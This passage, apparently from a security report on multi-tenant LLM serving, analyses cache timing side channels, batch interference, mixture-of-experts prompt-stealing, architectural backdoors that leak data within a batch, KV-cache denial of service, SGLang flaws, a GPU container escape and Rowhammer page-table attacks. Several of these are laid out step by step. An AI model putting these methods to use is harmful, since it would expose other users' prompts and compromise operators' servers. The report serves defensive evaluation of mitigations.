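Mirage doesn't meet the two-world definition, because it lets the first probe through without a delay, and that probe is enough to find out whether a known text is in the cache. When Sun and Xiao replayed Mirage's rules on records from two servers, the first probe gave an advantage of 0.24 for hits of 7,168 tokens, while later probes gave no measurable advantage. They were testing a competitor to their own design and had to choose some of Mirage's settings themselves, but the first-probe result follows directly from how Mirage works.

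Yan and Zhang accept this leak because they aim to stop an attacker from reconstructing a long secret, which takes many guesses, and one yes-or-no answer helps little. An operator can also protect against the first guess by setting the allowance to zero, but then every request with a sensitive opening takes about 417 ms instead of 150 ms, even when nobody is attacking.

Mirage probably doesn't stop the listeners either, though nobody has yet reported running the listener attack against it. It delays answers at the gateway but lets the GPU process other requests at full speed, and the attacker uses the listeners to measure that speed. The listeners contain unrelated text, so the attacker can keep them away from the openings that Mirage counts. Yan and Zhang randomise the order of answers to simultaneous guesses about the same opening, but they don't consider the timing of unrelated requests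 in their paper. Mirage may protect better against reconstruction than against a simple check, since the listener experiments didn't attempt reconstruction.

Isonomy protects the first guess, but by design it also doesn't address the listeners. In prediction mode, requests queued behind a hit still start earlier, so the attack should still work on a small or idle server, and Isonomy doesn't satisfy the strict definition there.

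Execution mode needs no padding because it fills the gap with other work. In 12,673 simulated scenarios where only filler went into the gap, a hit changed no request's timing, but the GPU also saved no work. Once real requests used the gap, some of them finished earlier, as the theorem requires. An attacker could try to get their own request into the gap, but in Sun and Xiao's tests this gave an advantage of at most 0.027.

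Their case for Isonomy is that customers of a large service can't observe the effect on other requests. They call the degree to which they can "load visibility", defined as how well other requests can tell whether a given request was there at all. If this is Λ(hit) when the request hits and Λ(miss) when it misses, then the attacker's advantage from watching other requests is at most

Λ(hit) + Λ(miss)

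An experiment on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Gemini compared a new prompt of roughly 100,000 tokens or more with one of just 64 tokens. Short requests sent around each prompt served as listeners. The long prompt clearly slowed its own response, which distinguished the two cases with an advantage of 0.79 to 0.997. The listeners showed no detectable difference, with upper limits on their advantage between 0.019 and 0.037. One listener should therefore detect a hit with an advantage of at most 2 × 0.037 = 0.074.

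This is good evidence that a simple version of the attack wouldn't work on these services at the times tested, but weaker evidence that a determined attacker would fail. The providers decide where each request runs, so many of the listeners may have been on different machines from the long prompt. Sun and Xiao tried to improve the odds of a shared machine by giving all the requests a common opening, but they ran only about 200 trials per service, which left the upper limit for OpenAI at 0.138. Combining the times of all 16 later listeners also gave looser limits, up to 0.17 in the first runs.

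The two papers give providers different advice. The earlier one recommends a separate salt for each trust domain and calls sharing between domains "a choice to leak, not a timing problem to be engineered away". The later one accepts sharing where load is invisible in practice. Both positions are consistent with the theorem, because the earlier paper requires protection even on an idle server, while the later one limits its claim to services that pass the test. An operator with few servers has little reason to expect to pass, so separate caches are safer. A larger operator can run the test before turning on sharing, since the test needs no shared cache.

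## How requests in one batch affect each other

Tenants A and B may have separate caches, but the model still processes their requests in the same steps, so A's request can change or delay B's answer even if the two requests share no text.

### Why the batch can change an answer

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

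A language model adds up thousands of numbers for each value it computes. Engines usually have several GPU programs, or kernels, for the same operation, and each may add in a different order. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Detent* that engines choose the kernel and its settings according to the batch. For very small batches, for example, many systems use split-k, which cuts one long sum into parts, computes them in parallel and then adds the results. When more requests arrive, the engine may switch to a kernel that adds everything in sequence, which changes the last digits of the result.

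This matters only when two candidate tokens are almost tied, but the rest of the answer may then diverge because the model continues from whichever token the engine picks. In a model that treats all tokens alike, the choice of kernel depends on the number of tokens in the other requests, not on their content. The wording of B's answer should therefore reveal at most how busy the server is, unless a cache hit has changed the amount of work in the batch.

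### What identical answers cost

A batch-invariant kernel gives a request exactly the same output regardless of what else is in the batch or where the request is placed in it. According to *Vosti* (2026), such kernels went from a blog post to production software in under a year. vLLM now has a batch-invariant mode, and SGLang has a deterministic mode.

Both modes are slow because they keep one conservative kernel for each operation. On models with 30 and 70 billion parameters, Xin and colleagues found that the two engines took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per output token in these modes as with standard settings. If customers can turn on such a mode for individual requests, one customer can also slow down everyone else in the batch. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which a single request that needed reproducible results forced the whole batch onto the slower kernels, and throughput fell by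 56%.

Methods with less overhead are appearing. Xin and colleagues point out that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant and that only the choice between them depends on the batch. Their system holds constant the few values that determine this choice, which raises the time per token by 4% to 17%. *BlockLock* (2026) instead keeps the shape of the batch constant, so that the engine always makes the same choice. This increased latency by 5.4% to 6.9% in tests with groups of four requests, while vLLM's own batch-invariant mode more than doubled it. *CoRun* (2026) also relies on repeatable shapes, which it gets by padding. Padding probably adds more overhead when demand varies, because the GPU has to process filler whenever there are too few real requests.

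*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports much lower overhead. DeepSeek wrote its own batch-invariant kernels for the model and says that the overhead in attention is negligible and that its matrix multiplication matches or beats split-k in most major cases. The overhead is probably lower because DeepSeek could tune its kernels for one family of models, while vLLM and SGLang have to support many models and GPUs.

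The engines' modes also don't yet produce identical results in every situation. *Vosti* varied the batch size, the number of prompt tokens per step and the reuse of cached prefixes, and both modes still produced different scores for the same tokens. Other tenants' traffic can affect how the engine divides a prompt into steps, so it might still change an answer with the mode on. An operator who promises identical answers should test the exact configuration that customers will use.

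### When one request displaces another's tokens

Many large models are mixtures of experts. In some of their layers, a small network called a router sends each token to only a few of the layer's subnetworks, or experts. Mixtral-8×7B, an open model of this type, has 46.7 billion parameters but uses only 12.9 billion for each token.

Some implementations limit how many tokens each expert may process at once:

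capacity = *k* × *C* × *B* × *T* / *n*

Here *B* is the number of prompts in the batch, *T* the number of tokens in each, *n* the number of experts and *k* the number of experts per token. *C* is a margin for uneven demand. When an expert is full, further tokens skip it and go on to the next layer.

Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, showed that an attacker can fill an expert on purpose. They ran Mixtral on a batch of eight 12-token prompts, with two of eight experts per token and *C* = 1.6, so each expert had room for 2 × 1.6 × 96 / 8 ≈ 38 tokens. The first seven prompts were the attacker's, and the last was the victim's, which asked for 1 + 1. The attacker changed tokens at random and kept the changes that made "2" a less likely answer. After about 60 rounds, the attacker's tokens had filled one expert, leaving no room for one of the victim's tokens,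 and the most likely answer changed from "2" to "1".

This was a toy experiment. Mixtral has no capacity limit by default, so Hayes and colleagues had to add one. The model also gave "2" a probability of only 26% before the attack. The attack failed when *C* was 2 or more and when the server shuffled the batch.

A second attack could read the victim's text. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, studied expert-choice routing, in which each expert picks the highest-scoring tokens from the whole batch. An attacker who knows how a message begins can test a guess at its next token:

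1. The attacker sends prompts that fill an expert until one place is left, just where the victim's next token would go.
2. They also send the known beginning followed by their guess. If the guess is right, the two tokens have the same score, and the software breaks the tie by their order in the batch.
3. They send everything again with the guess and the victim's message in the opposite order. If the expert takes the guessed token in one order but not in the other, the guess was right.

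Yona and colleagues recovered 996 of 1,000 common English words, using about 100 queries per letter. The attacker needed a copy of the model, control over the order of the batch, and the victim's message in the same batch as every query. They tested only the first two layers of Mixtral, replaced its usual routing, and rounded its router weights to make ties more likely.

Neither attack works if every token gets the experts it needs. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that the model drops no tokens during training or inference. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) describes dropless routing, a general method for this that lets experts take uneven numbers of tokens without a fixed limit. According to *Capacity Overflow* (2026), however, vision models with experts typically still enforce a hard limit on tokens per expert that grows with the batch, so an operator who mixes customers' images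 in one batch should check for it.

Requests can still affect each other under dropless routing. The number of tokens that reach an expert depends on what other tenants wrote, and it can affect how fast the step runs and which kernel is used. Different kernels can round differently, so in principle a model's answer to one tenant could depend slightly on another tenant's text. Batch-invariant kernels would prevent this, but the timing could still depend on other tenants' text.

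### Models that mix requests

Someone can also deliberately build a model to pass data between requests. In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025), Küchler, Petrov and colleagues from ETH Zurich and Google DeepMind added a few operations to the files of ordinary language models. The models behaved normally until a prompt began with a secret trigger phrase. The added operations then copied data from one position in the batch to another.

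One version of the attack sent the victim's answer to the attacker, and another sent the victim an answer meant for the attacker. Both always work once the trigger is present, because they copy memory. A third version pushed the model's internal values in a chosen direction, for example to make it repeat the victim's question in its answer. On three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, this third version worked in 88% to 100% of cases when the attacker chose the best layer, compared with 5% to 8% for the unmodified models.

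The attacker has to get the altered model onto the server and can't normally choose whose requests share the batch. Küchler and colleagues think the main risk comes from models that third parties convert to another format or fine-tune, then post on public sites such as Hugging Face.

Their defence examines the model's graph, the list of operations that turn inputs into outputs, before anyone uses it. Each user's input gets a number as its label. For every value in the graph, the checker keeps the lowest and highest labels that could have influenced it:

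(*a*, *b*) combined with (*c*, *d*) = (min(*a*, *c*), max(*b*, *d*))

If A has label 1 and B has label 2, a value that depends only on A has the pair (1, 1). Multiplying it by a model weight, which has a neutral label, leaves the pair unchanged, but adding one of B's values changes it to (1, 2). If no output has two different labels, the checker has proved that each user's output depends only on that user's input. Otherwise, the model may leak. Two numbers are enough for a batch of any size because the checker only tests whether they differ.

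Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 1,680 ONNX model files from Hugging Face. It proved 361 safe and found that 269 mixed data between requests. It reached neither conclusion for the other 1,050. The checker requires fixed data sizes and a rule for every operation, and many files may not have met these requirements.

The 269 leaks were accidental and came from dynamic quantization, which converts values to 8-bit integers while the model runs. The operation divides the range between the smallest and largest values into 255 equal steps. In the affected models, it takes that range from the whole batch.

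Suppose A's values lie between −1 and 1. Each step is then 2/255, or about 0.008, and the value 0.35 is rounded to 0.353. If B's request contains the value 50, the range becomes −1 to 50, each step is 51/255 = 0.2, and A's 0.35 is rounded to 0.4. A's result is less accurate, and the change reveals something about the largest value in B's request. Küchler and colleagues consider this leak hard to exploit. Calculating the range separately for each request would remove it.

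The check took less than 30 minutes even for the most complex models, and an operator needs to run it only once per model. But each proof covers a single set of input sizes, so it could miss a backdoor that is active only at other sizes. The checker can't yet handle models whose data sizes change as they run. It also assumes that the server builds batches and manages the KV cache correctly, so it would not have found the fault behind the Workers AI leak, which was in the engine.

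### How a long prompt holds up the queue

Delay is a much more common form of interference than a changed answer. With a budget of 2,048 tokens per step, a prompt of 131,072 tokens takes

131,072 / 2,048 = 64 steps

A full step takes about 156 milliseconds for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an L40S GPU, so tenant A's prompt occupies the server for about 10 seconds. Sun and Xiao describe how the engine schedules an unfinished prompt first in the next step, before it admits new requests. If tenant B sends a short question just after A's prompt starts, B may wait about 10 seconds for the first token.

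This estimate doesn't account for attention taking more computation as the prompt is processed, since each new part has to attend to everything before it. By a rough count of operations, attention over the whole prompt takes about twice as much arithmetic as the rest of the model, so the wait could be closer to 30 seconds.

Tenants who are already receiving answers are delayed less. Each of them gets one token per step, or about six per second at first. Their tokens keep arriving only because the engine processes the 131,072-token prompt in chunks. If it processed the whole prompt in one step, every other answer would stop until that step ended.

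Long answers are much less disruptive than long prompts, because a request in decode uses only one token of the budget per step. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) mixed 40 short requests with eight longer ones of 800 tokens each, and the median short request took only 2% to 7% longer. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* tested prompts designed to make a model write as much as possible. Even when the attacker sent half to three quarters of all requests, other users' time to first token rose by only about 3% to 6%. Long answers become more disruptive when they fill the memory.

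### When one tenant fills the memory

A long request can exhaust GPU memory even when the user intends no harm. *NELSSA* (2026) shows this on an H100 with 94 GB, where a long request took up so much of the KV cache that the engine could run nothing else. Short requests had to queue until it finished.

*Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* turns this into a two-stage attack. The attacker first sends prompts that lead to long answers, until the KV cache is nearly full. The server admits requests in order of arrival, so if the request at the front of the queue needs more cache blocks than are free, it holds up every request behind it, including those that would fit.

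The attacker then adds small requests to push the cache just over its limit. The engine makes room by dropping the cache of the most recently admitted request and later has to repeat that request's prefill, so a few extra tokens from the attacker can force the server to recompute thousands of another user's tokens. The attacker estimates how full the memory is by measuring the time between tokens in their own answers, which grows as the GPU reads more cached data in each step.

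The experiments used vLLM 0.11.2 on L40S GPUs. The table shows the effect on ordinary users of an attack with plain-text prompts.

| Model | Average time to first token, normal | Average under attack | Slowest 1% under attack | Time per later token, normal and under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 s | 11 s | Over 400 s | 35 and 194 ms |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 s | 98 s | Over 167 s | 68 and 244 ms |
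| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 s | 5.3 s | Over 110 s | 38 and 90 ms |

Each attack took 180 to 321 requests and cost less than a dollar at typical API prices. Users with short prompts often had the largest relative increase in time to first token. On Qwen3-8B, that time grew 76-fold for short instructions and 41-fold for long conversations.

Spreading the model over eight GPUs provided enough memory to defeat an attack of the same strength, so a large service is a harder target, though a long context window lets an attacker fill memory with fewer requests. The attacker also had to train the memory estimator on matching hardware. If the provider releases tokens in groups instead of one by one, the estimator stops working and the attack becomes less efficient.

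It is hard to tell how often one tenant seriously delays another on a real service. Li and colleagues list isolation between tenants as an open problem in KV cache management. They say progress requires request records from services with many tenants and measurements that trace slow responses to their causes.

Software faults can cause even longer delays without filling the memory. In the vLLM case that Zhao and colleagues found, one client repeatedly sent the same valid request, one at a time. Before the attack, eight other clients had completed 3,618 requests, with a median time to first token of 12 milliseconds. During the 47-minute attack, only 16 of their requests received a first token. The operating system kept suspending the part of vLLM that runs all clients' requests on the GPU, so a fairer queue would not have helped. On SGLang, a particular mix of valid requests for a base model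 and two customised versions of it crashed the server within about ten seconds.

### Limits, turns and separate pools

Providers commonly limit how many tokens each customer may send per minute. Under this limit, 256 prompts of 512 tokens count the same as one prompt of 131,072 tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, each short prompt needs 64 MiB of cache and soon releases it, while the long one holds 16 GiB until its answer is complete.

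Cunningham (2026), in *Token Management in Multi-Tenant AI Inference Platforms*, proposes giving each tenant an allowance of tokens per second, bytes of KV cache and simultaneous requests. Tenants who exceed their allowance lose priority. In an overload test, the system held back low-priority traffic so that tenants with guaranteed service received 99% of their responses within 1.2 seconds, compared with 19 seconds or more when it admitted everyone.

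A strict memory limit would stop a single tenant from filling the cache, but it can rule out the long prompts that customers are paying for. One of Cunningham's examples allows 2 GiB of cache, which would hold 16,384 tokens for Llama-3.1-8B, an eighth of the model's context window. Like any other limit, a memory limit also has to apply to each legal entity, not just each account.

Fair scheduling determines which tenant's requests the server processes next. *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (2024) introduced the Virtual Token Counter, which counts the tokens the server has processed for each tenant and serves the tenant with the lowest count. If tenant A has just used 131,072 tokens, tenant B can send more than 400 prompts of 300 tokens before A's next turn. When a tenant returns after a quiet period, the scheduler raises that tenant's count so that the tenant can't claim all the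 time it didn't use.

Commercial systems now include similar methods. Cohere's *LLM Serving Fairness* (2026) describes a queue for each organisation and a scheduler that takes turns between the queues. If one organisation sends 10,000 requests at once and another sends five, the second still gets its turn in every round. For chat models, though, Cohere counts each request as one unit whatever its length, and acknowledges that one customer's long prompts can still take GPU time from others. It counts tokens only for simpler models that process documents in batches. NVIDIA's *Deficit Round Robin Queue Scheduling* describes a router that weights requests by their tokens but takes turns between classes of traffic, so an operator would need to give each tenant its own class to separate tenants.

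Taking turns doesn't help B once A's long prompt is running. Red Hat (2026) presents a feature in llm-d that holds each tenant's requests in a separate queue when the servers are nearly full. In a test where one tenant sent a large burst, that tenant bore most of the delay. But the feature acts only before a request reaches vLLM. To protect B after that point, the engine would have to limit how much of each step's token budget one prompt may use. If A's prompt could use only half the budget, it would need 128 steps instead of 64, and each step would have room for 1,024 tokens from other tenants.

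Rules that favour short requests put long ones at a disadvantage. *Justitia* (2025) warns that schedulers designed for efficiency can starve agents with large tasks, and proposes limiting how much longer any agent takes than it would with an equal share of the server.

Running long prompts on separate servers avoids the conflict. *Dual-Pool Token-Budget Routing for Cost-Efficient and Reliable LLM Serving* (2026) reports that 80% of requests in a public dataset from Microsoft's Azure cloud fit in 2,000 tokens and 95% in 8,000. These shorter requests then no longer wait behind long prompts. The split can also save memory, since in the paper's example a GPU has room for 128 requests of 8,000 tokens but only 16 of 64,000.

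The disadvantage of separate pools for short and long prompts is the sharp boundary between them. *FleetOpt* (2026) points out that a request slightly over the limit for short prompts takes one of the few places in the long pool, even though it uses a fraction of the memory set aside for it. Engines such as vLLM allocate memory in small blocks, so the waste may be smaller in practice, unless the operator reserves the unused memory to avoid dropping requests later.

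Running prefill and decode on separate machines protects only answers that are already in progress. A long prompt can still delay other new prompts on the same prefill server. Chen and colleagues reduce this risk at Cloudflare by estimating how many tokens each server still has to process and sending new requests to the less busy ones. Tenants with long prompts will still compete for the servers that can handle those prompts.

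## Isolation by processes, virtual machines and GPU partitions

Operating systems, cloud platforms and GPUs can isolate programs from one another, but tenants of one API usually share a single program, the serving engine. Their prompts are all data within that program, so these mechanisms can't separate them unless each tenant has its own instance of the engine. In a shared service, these mechanisms can still limit what an attacker reaches after taking over the engine.

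### What each layer separates

The basic unit of isolation is the process, a running program with its own memory. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA GPUs keep processes separate. Each process has a private set of memory addresses, which page tables in GPU memory translate into physical locations. The GPU driver, which runs with high privileges on the host, sets up the page tables. Process B can't read process A's memory because none of B's addresses translate to locations in that memory.

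A container packages a program with its files and restricts which other programs, files and networks the program can use. Containers on one host normally share the host's operating system and GPU driver. A virtual machine has its own operating system, and the hypervisor isolates it from other virtual machines.

Several programs can share one GPU by taking turns (time-sharing) or by running side by side. On large data-centre GPUs, NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature instead divides the hardware into partitions, each with its own processing units, memory and section of the cache.

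| Layer | What it separates | What tenants still share |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Memory addresses on the host and the GPU | Operating system, GPU driver, GPU |
| Container | Also files and the view of other programs | Operating system, GPU driver, often the GPU |
| Virtual machine | Also the operating system | Hypervisor and physical machine |
| GPU time-sharing | The times at which programs run | All of the GPU's hardware |
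| MIG partition | Processing units, memory and cache sections | Some GPU-wide circuits, and the driver if tenants use containers |
| Network partition | Which machines can exchange data | Cables and switches |

### Taking over the engine

An attacker who can run code inside a shared engine can reach other tenants without breaking any of these layers, because the engine's memory contains all tenants' prompts and caches. The attacker can also change the answers they receive.

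On 30 July 2026, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published six flaws in SGLang. The most serious let anyone who could reach the server over the network run commands on it without a password. SGLang's function for loading small additions to a model accepts data in Python's pickle format, which can contain instructions that run during loading. SGLang checked the data against a list of forbidden instructions, but the list was incomplete.

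Two other flaws allowed code execution under narrower conditions. One required an optional debugging component, and the other involved loading model weights from a repository. A fourth flaw revealed the server's API keys if the operator had set only an administrator key. A fifth let an attacker copy the model's weights if the operator had set no keys at all.

A public service can block most of these attacks by forwarding only ordinary model requests and keeping administrative functions on a private network. The sixth flaw is harder to block this way because it affects a chat function. A customer can supply the address of an image, and SGLang fetches it without checking where it leads. If the address points to a file on the server or to an internal service, the customer may be able to read secrets.

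CERT/CC wrote that no patches were available and that it had been unable to coordinate with SGLang's developers. The security company Wiz says in *CVE-2026-15971*, its page on the debugging flaw, that a patch for it appeared the same day. vLLM is similarly exposed in the Ray clusters mentioned earlier, where anyone who can run code can do anything the server can.

Another CERT/CC note describes how an attacker can prepare a model file that runs code when SGLang uses the model to rank documents. A service that lets customers upload their own models should therefore run each customer's models in a separate instance, even if a shared engine could load them all.

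### Escaping from a GPU container

If each tenant's engine has its own container, an attacker has to get out of one container to reach the others. A flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, made this easy for customers who could run their own container images. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026), in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, explain how it works:

1. The attacker builds a container image that includes a harmful code library. The image also sets a variable called LD_PRELOAD, which tells programs to load that library when they start.
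2. Before the container starts, the toolkit runs a helper program on the host with full administrator rights, known as root.
3. The helper inherits the variable from the image and loads the attacker's library.
4. The library's code runs as root on the host, outside the container.

NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8 by keeping such variables away from the helper. But the attack still worked when Nanos and colleagues tried it at several cloud providers in 2026. In those tests the host was a virtual machine, so the escape gave them control of that machine but not of the physical server. They didn't try to break out of the virtual machine.

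### Tests of 25 AI clouds

These attempts were part of a larger study by SemiAnalysis, a research company that commercially rates providers specialising in GPU rental. Between April and July 2026, it used publicly known flaws to test 32 clusters from 25 of these providers and checked for configuration mistakes. Its examples show what can go wrong at individual companies, but not how common each fault is.

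In the worst case, a tenant could run code in another tenant's environment. The provider used vCluster, which gives each customer what looks like a separate cluster for running containers. vCluster's documentation recommends separate machines for each tenant, but the provider had several tenants sharing machines. The installed software was more than two years out of date, network rules did not properly block traffic between tenants, and the program that manages containers on each machine was reachable from the internet. Nanos and colleagues found three possible ways to attack another tenant. They built one of these attacks in an afternoon and demonstrated it on a second account of their own.

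One of the other tenants sold access to open models, including through OpenRouter. Its customers' prompts were at risk even if its serving engine worked perfectly. An attacker might also have been able to change the answers, which is especially dangerous for coding agents that run commands from a model's response without asking the user. The provider fixed the problem after several months of reminders, mostly by upgrading vCluster and following vCluster's recommendations.

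At another provider, the page where customers monitored their machines used a key that could read every tenant's logs and metrics, including request counts and times to first token from vLLM. An attacker planning to fill a server's memory could use these metrics to tell how busy the server is without probing it.

The clusters' internal networks had similar mistakes. InfiniBand, a fast network for linking GPU servers, uses partition keys to control which machines can see each other. One provider had created a new partition for its customer but left the default one active, so the testers could list 532 machines and other endpoints. At another provider, the testers could find 80 machines on the network, but their own four couldn't reach each other with a standard test. Neither test exposed prompts, but the same kind of network can carry KV caches between prefill and decode servers, so its partitions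 matter more in disaggregated serving.

Renting a whole machine avoids many of these problems, but not all. Many GPU servers have a BlueField network card, which contains a small computer that can enforce the separation between customers' networks. By default, the card trusts the server's administrator, and a customer who rents the whole server often has that role. Nanos and colleagues found at least one server where the customer had a direct link to the card's internal computer, though they didn't report taking over the card. If an attacker did take it over, reinstalling the server's operating system before the next customer arrived would not remove the attacker's changes, because the card has its own storage.

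### Flipping bits in GPU memory

Some attacks, such as Rowhammer, don't depend on a mistake by the provider. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, and reading one row rapidly and repeatedly can drain charge from nearby rows until some of their bits flip. A Rowhammer attacker has to run their own code on the GPU, so an ordinary API customer would first need to take over the serving engine.

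*GPUHammer* (2025) was the first demonstration on a GPU of Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing nearby rows. It flipped eight bits on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. The attack produced no flips on an A100, which uses HBM memory instead, or on a laptop RTX 3080. According to The Hacker News (2025), NVIDIA urged customers to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the memory can repair small errors.

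*GPUBreach* used such flips to reach other programs' memory on an A6000 with ECC turned off. Its method attacks the page tables:

1. The attacker allocates and frees memory until the driver places one of the attacker's page tables in a row with a known weak bit.
2. The attacker reads neighbouring rows until the bit flips. One of the attacker's addresses now leads to a different physical location.
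3. If this location holds the attacker's own data, the attacker frees it and gets the driver to put another of the attacker's page tables there.
4. The attacker can now edit that page table and use it to read or change any part of GPU memory.

With this access, Lin and colleagues stole encryption keys and model weights from other processes on the same GPU. By changing one instruction in a widely used NVIDIA library, they reduced the accuracy of image and other models from as high as 80% to zero. Since the attacker can read the whole memory, the KV cache of another tenant's engine would also be exposed. The attack also gave them root on the host, even with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU is hardware that restricts which parts of the host's memory a device can use, but the attack corrupted driver data that the GPU was allowed to change.

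*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu et al., 2026) then showed that ECC was not enough on these cards. Earlier attacks spent much of their time on decoy rows that occupy the memory's built-in protection. *GPUThor* reads the rows next to the target far more often than the decoys. This produced about 114,000 bit flips per gigabyte on an A6000 without ECC, compared with 16 for *GPUHammer*.

ECC on these cards can repair one flipped bit in 16 bytes and detect two, but three can pass unnoticed. With ECC on, the attack caused an error the card couldn't repair about once an hour, and each one stopped every program on the GPU. If a cloud server takes 0.3 hours to recover and the next error comes 1.02 hours later, the share of time lost is

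0.3 / (1.02 + 0.3) ≈ 23%

The group also gained root on the host with ECC turned on. After a two-bit error, the attacker's program keeps running for about 10 milliseconds, long enough to finish the attack if the IOMMU is off. An undetected three-bit error gives the attacker as much time as they need and works even with the IOMMU on, but the group found only one suitable error of this kind. Finding the right bits took four days, and the attack took less than two minutes. These root attacks assumed no other tenant was using the GPU, so they don't show how well the method works on a busy shared card.

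| Attack | Cards with flipped bits | ECC | Main effect | NVIDIA's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GPUHammer* | RTX A6000 | Off | Damaged model weights | Turn on ECC |
| *GPUBreach* | RTX A6000 | Off | Access to all GPU memory, and root on the host | It might update its security notice |
| *GPUThor* | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | On for the A6000 crash and root tests | Hourly crashes, and root on the host | Combine ECC with the IOMMU, monitor errors and review GPU sharing |

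According to OSG (2026), a consortium for shared research computing, NVIDIA's latest advice is that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to the host. That fits the attack using two-bit errors, but the attack using a three-bit error succeeded with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU also controls access only to the host's memory, so it doesn't protect one tenant's GPU memory from another tenant.

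NVIDIA also recommends its data-centre products for customers who need more assurance. The available tests mostly support this. *GPUThor* found no bit flips on the A10, L4, L40 or A30, but its attack patterns may not suit these cards, and the A30 was the only card in that test with HBM memory. *GPUBreach* reports that an earlier NVIDIA notice suggests several generations may be affected, including Hopper, the H100's generation.

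A single flipped bit could also affect many tenants who share a cached prompt. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, flipped individual bits in vLLM's prefix cache and compared the answers before and after. They did this in software because nobody has yet shown a Rowhammer attack on a chosen cache block. For 13 of the 16 bit positions in a stored number, the answers almost always remained fluent, though some had different content, such as one in which "Helium" became "Oxygen".

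Requests with a different opening were unaffected, but the damaged block affected every request that used it until it left the cache. Separate caches would confine the damage to one tenant. Verifying a checksum before each use would catch any single flipped bit, and Yamamoto and Matsuura measured negligible overhead for this check.

### Signals across partitions and GPU links

MIG partitions should prevent tenants from competing for most of a GPU's hardware, but researchers keep finding parts that partitions share. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) describes a leak through a cache of address translations that MIG didn't divide properly. *Veiled Pathways* describes other leaks, including one through changes in GPU memory speed. *Behind Bars*, by Gu, Levine and colleagues, reports a side channel in the data cache, which MIG does divide.

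Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, studied NVIDIA's GH200, which joins a Hopper GPU to an Arm processor so that the GPU can use the host's memory directly. Once a GPU program has read a 64 KB page of host memory 256 times, the driver moves the page to the GPU. The GPU has a limited number of counters for this, and the following test showed that partitions share them:

1. A program in one partition reads a page 254 times, two short of the threshold.
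2. A program in another partition reads many pages of its own, which also need counters.
3. The first program reads its page twice more. If the driver doesn't move the page, the second program has displaced its counter.

This happened reliably once the second program used about 360 to 380 pages. Two cooperating programs could use the effect to send each other about 8,500 bits per second across partitions. A program could also use it to identify with 94% accuracy which of ten workloads another tenant was running, if the workload kept its data in host memory.

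The partitions also share the driver, which creates a second channel. Nazaraliyev and colleagues measured how long the driver took to move pages and used these timings to tell different language models apart with roughly 90% accuracy. They also estimated the number of tokens in a prompt to within 4.6 on average, but the attack did not reveal the text. Leaking prompt length falls outside the two-world definition, but a customer who pays for a separate partition may still expect the length to be private.

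NVIDIA replied that it doesn't consider this a security issue because the leak is coarse and untrusted tenants don't share NVLink, its fast connection between chips. Nazaraliyev and colleagues answer that the attack doesn't require tenants to share NVLink. The finding is particularly relevant to long contexts because their large KV caches are a common reason for a GPU to use the host's memory.

Tenants have shared NVLink in at least one public cloud. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) rented virtual machines on Google Cloud whose V100 GPUs were linked by NVLink. The machines belonged to separate tenants in the test and didn't communicate. By installing an older GPU driver in their own virtual machine, the attacker could read counters that included the victim's traffic and identify which 3D character the victim was rendering, with an F1 score above 88%. The F1 score combines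 the share of cases an attack finds with the share of its answers that are right.

NVIDIA had already released a driver update that can restrict access to the counters, but this doesn't help if attackers can choose their own driver. Zhang and colleagues tested only the P100 and V100, which are several generations old. When a model is spread over several GPUs, longer prompts usually cause more traffic between the GPUs, so similar counters could probably reveal roughly how long a prompt is.

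Other attacks work on GPUs that tenants share without MIG. Jin, Guo and Zhang showed that an attacker in one virtual machine can learn about another's work on a shared GPU by filling a cache of address translations and checking which entries the other machine displaces. In *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured how long other programs' turns lasted on a time-shared GPU and used the pattern to recover details of a neural network's design. None of these attacks recovered the text of a prompt, so they endanger an API customer less than a fault in the engine does.

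### When a long context outgrows its partition

A separate engine for each tenant needs its own copy of the model's weights, which leaves less memory for the KV cache. Llama-3.1-8B has 16 GB of weights and needs 128 KiB of cache per token. The table shows the effect of dividing an 80 GB H100 into equal parts. Actual partition sizes differ slightly, and the engine also needs some working memory.

| Share of the GPU | Memory | Left for the cache | Longest possible request |
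|---|---|---|---|
| Whole GPU | 80 GB | 64 GB | 131,072 tokens, the model's limit |
| Half | 40 GB | 24 GB | 131,072 tokens |
| Quarter | 20 GB | 4 GB | About 30,500 tokens |
| Eighth | 10 GB | None | The weights don't fit |

With four partitions, each tenant can use less than a quarter of the model's context window. The total cache space falls from about 488,000 tokens to 122,000 because the GPU stores four copies of the weights. Unlike in a shared engine, a tenant can't use another partition's free space for a long request.

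Larger models can't run in partitions at all. With a cache of 128 KiB per token, a request of a million tokens wouldn't fit even on a whole H100. Newer designs such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash have much smaller caches, which removes much of this problem, but the weights still have to fit. Moving the cache to host memory also makes room, but access is slower and, on the GH200, the cache may be exposed to the side channels described in *PAGE404*.

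### What each arrangement costs

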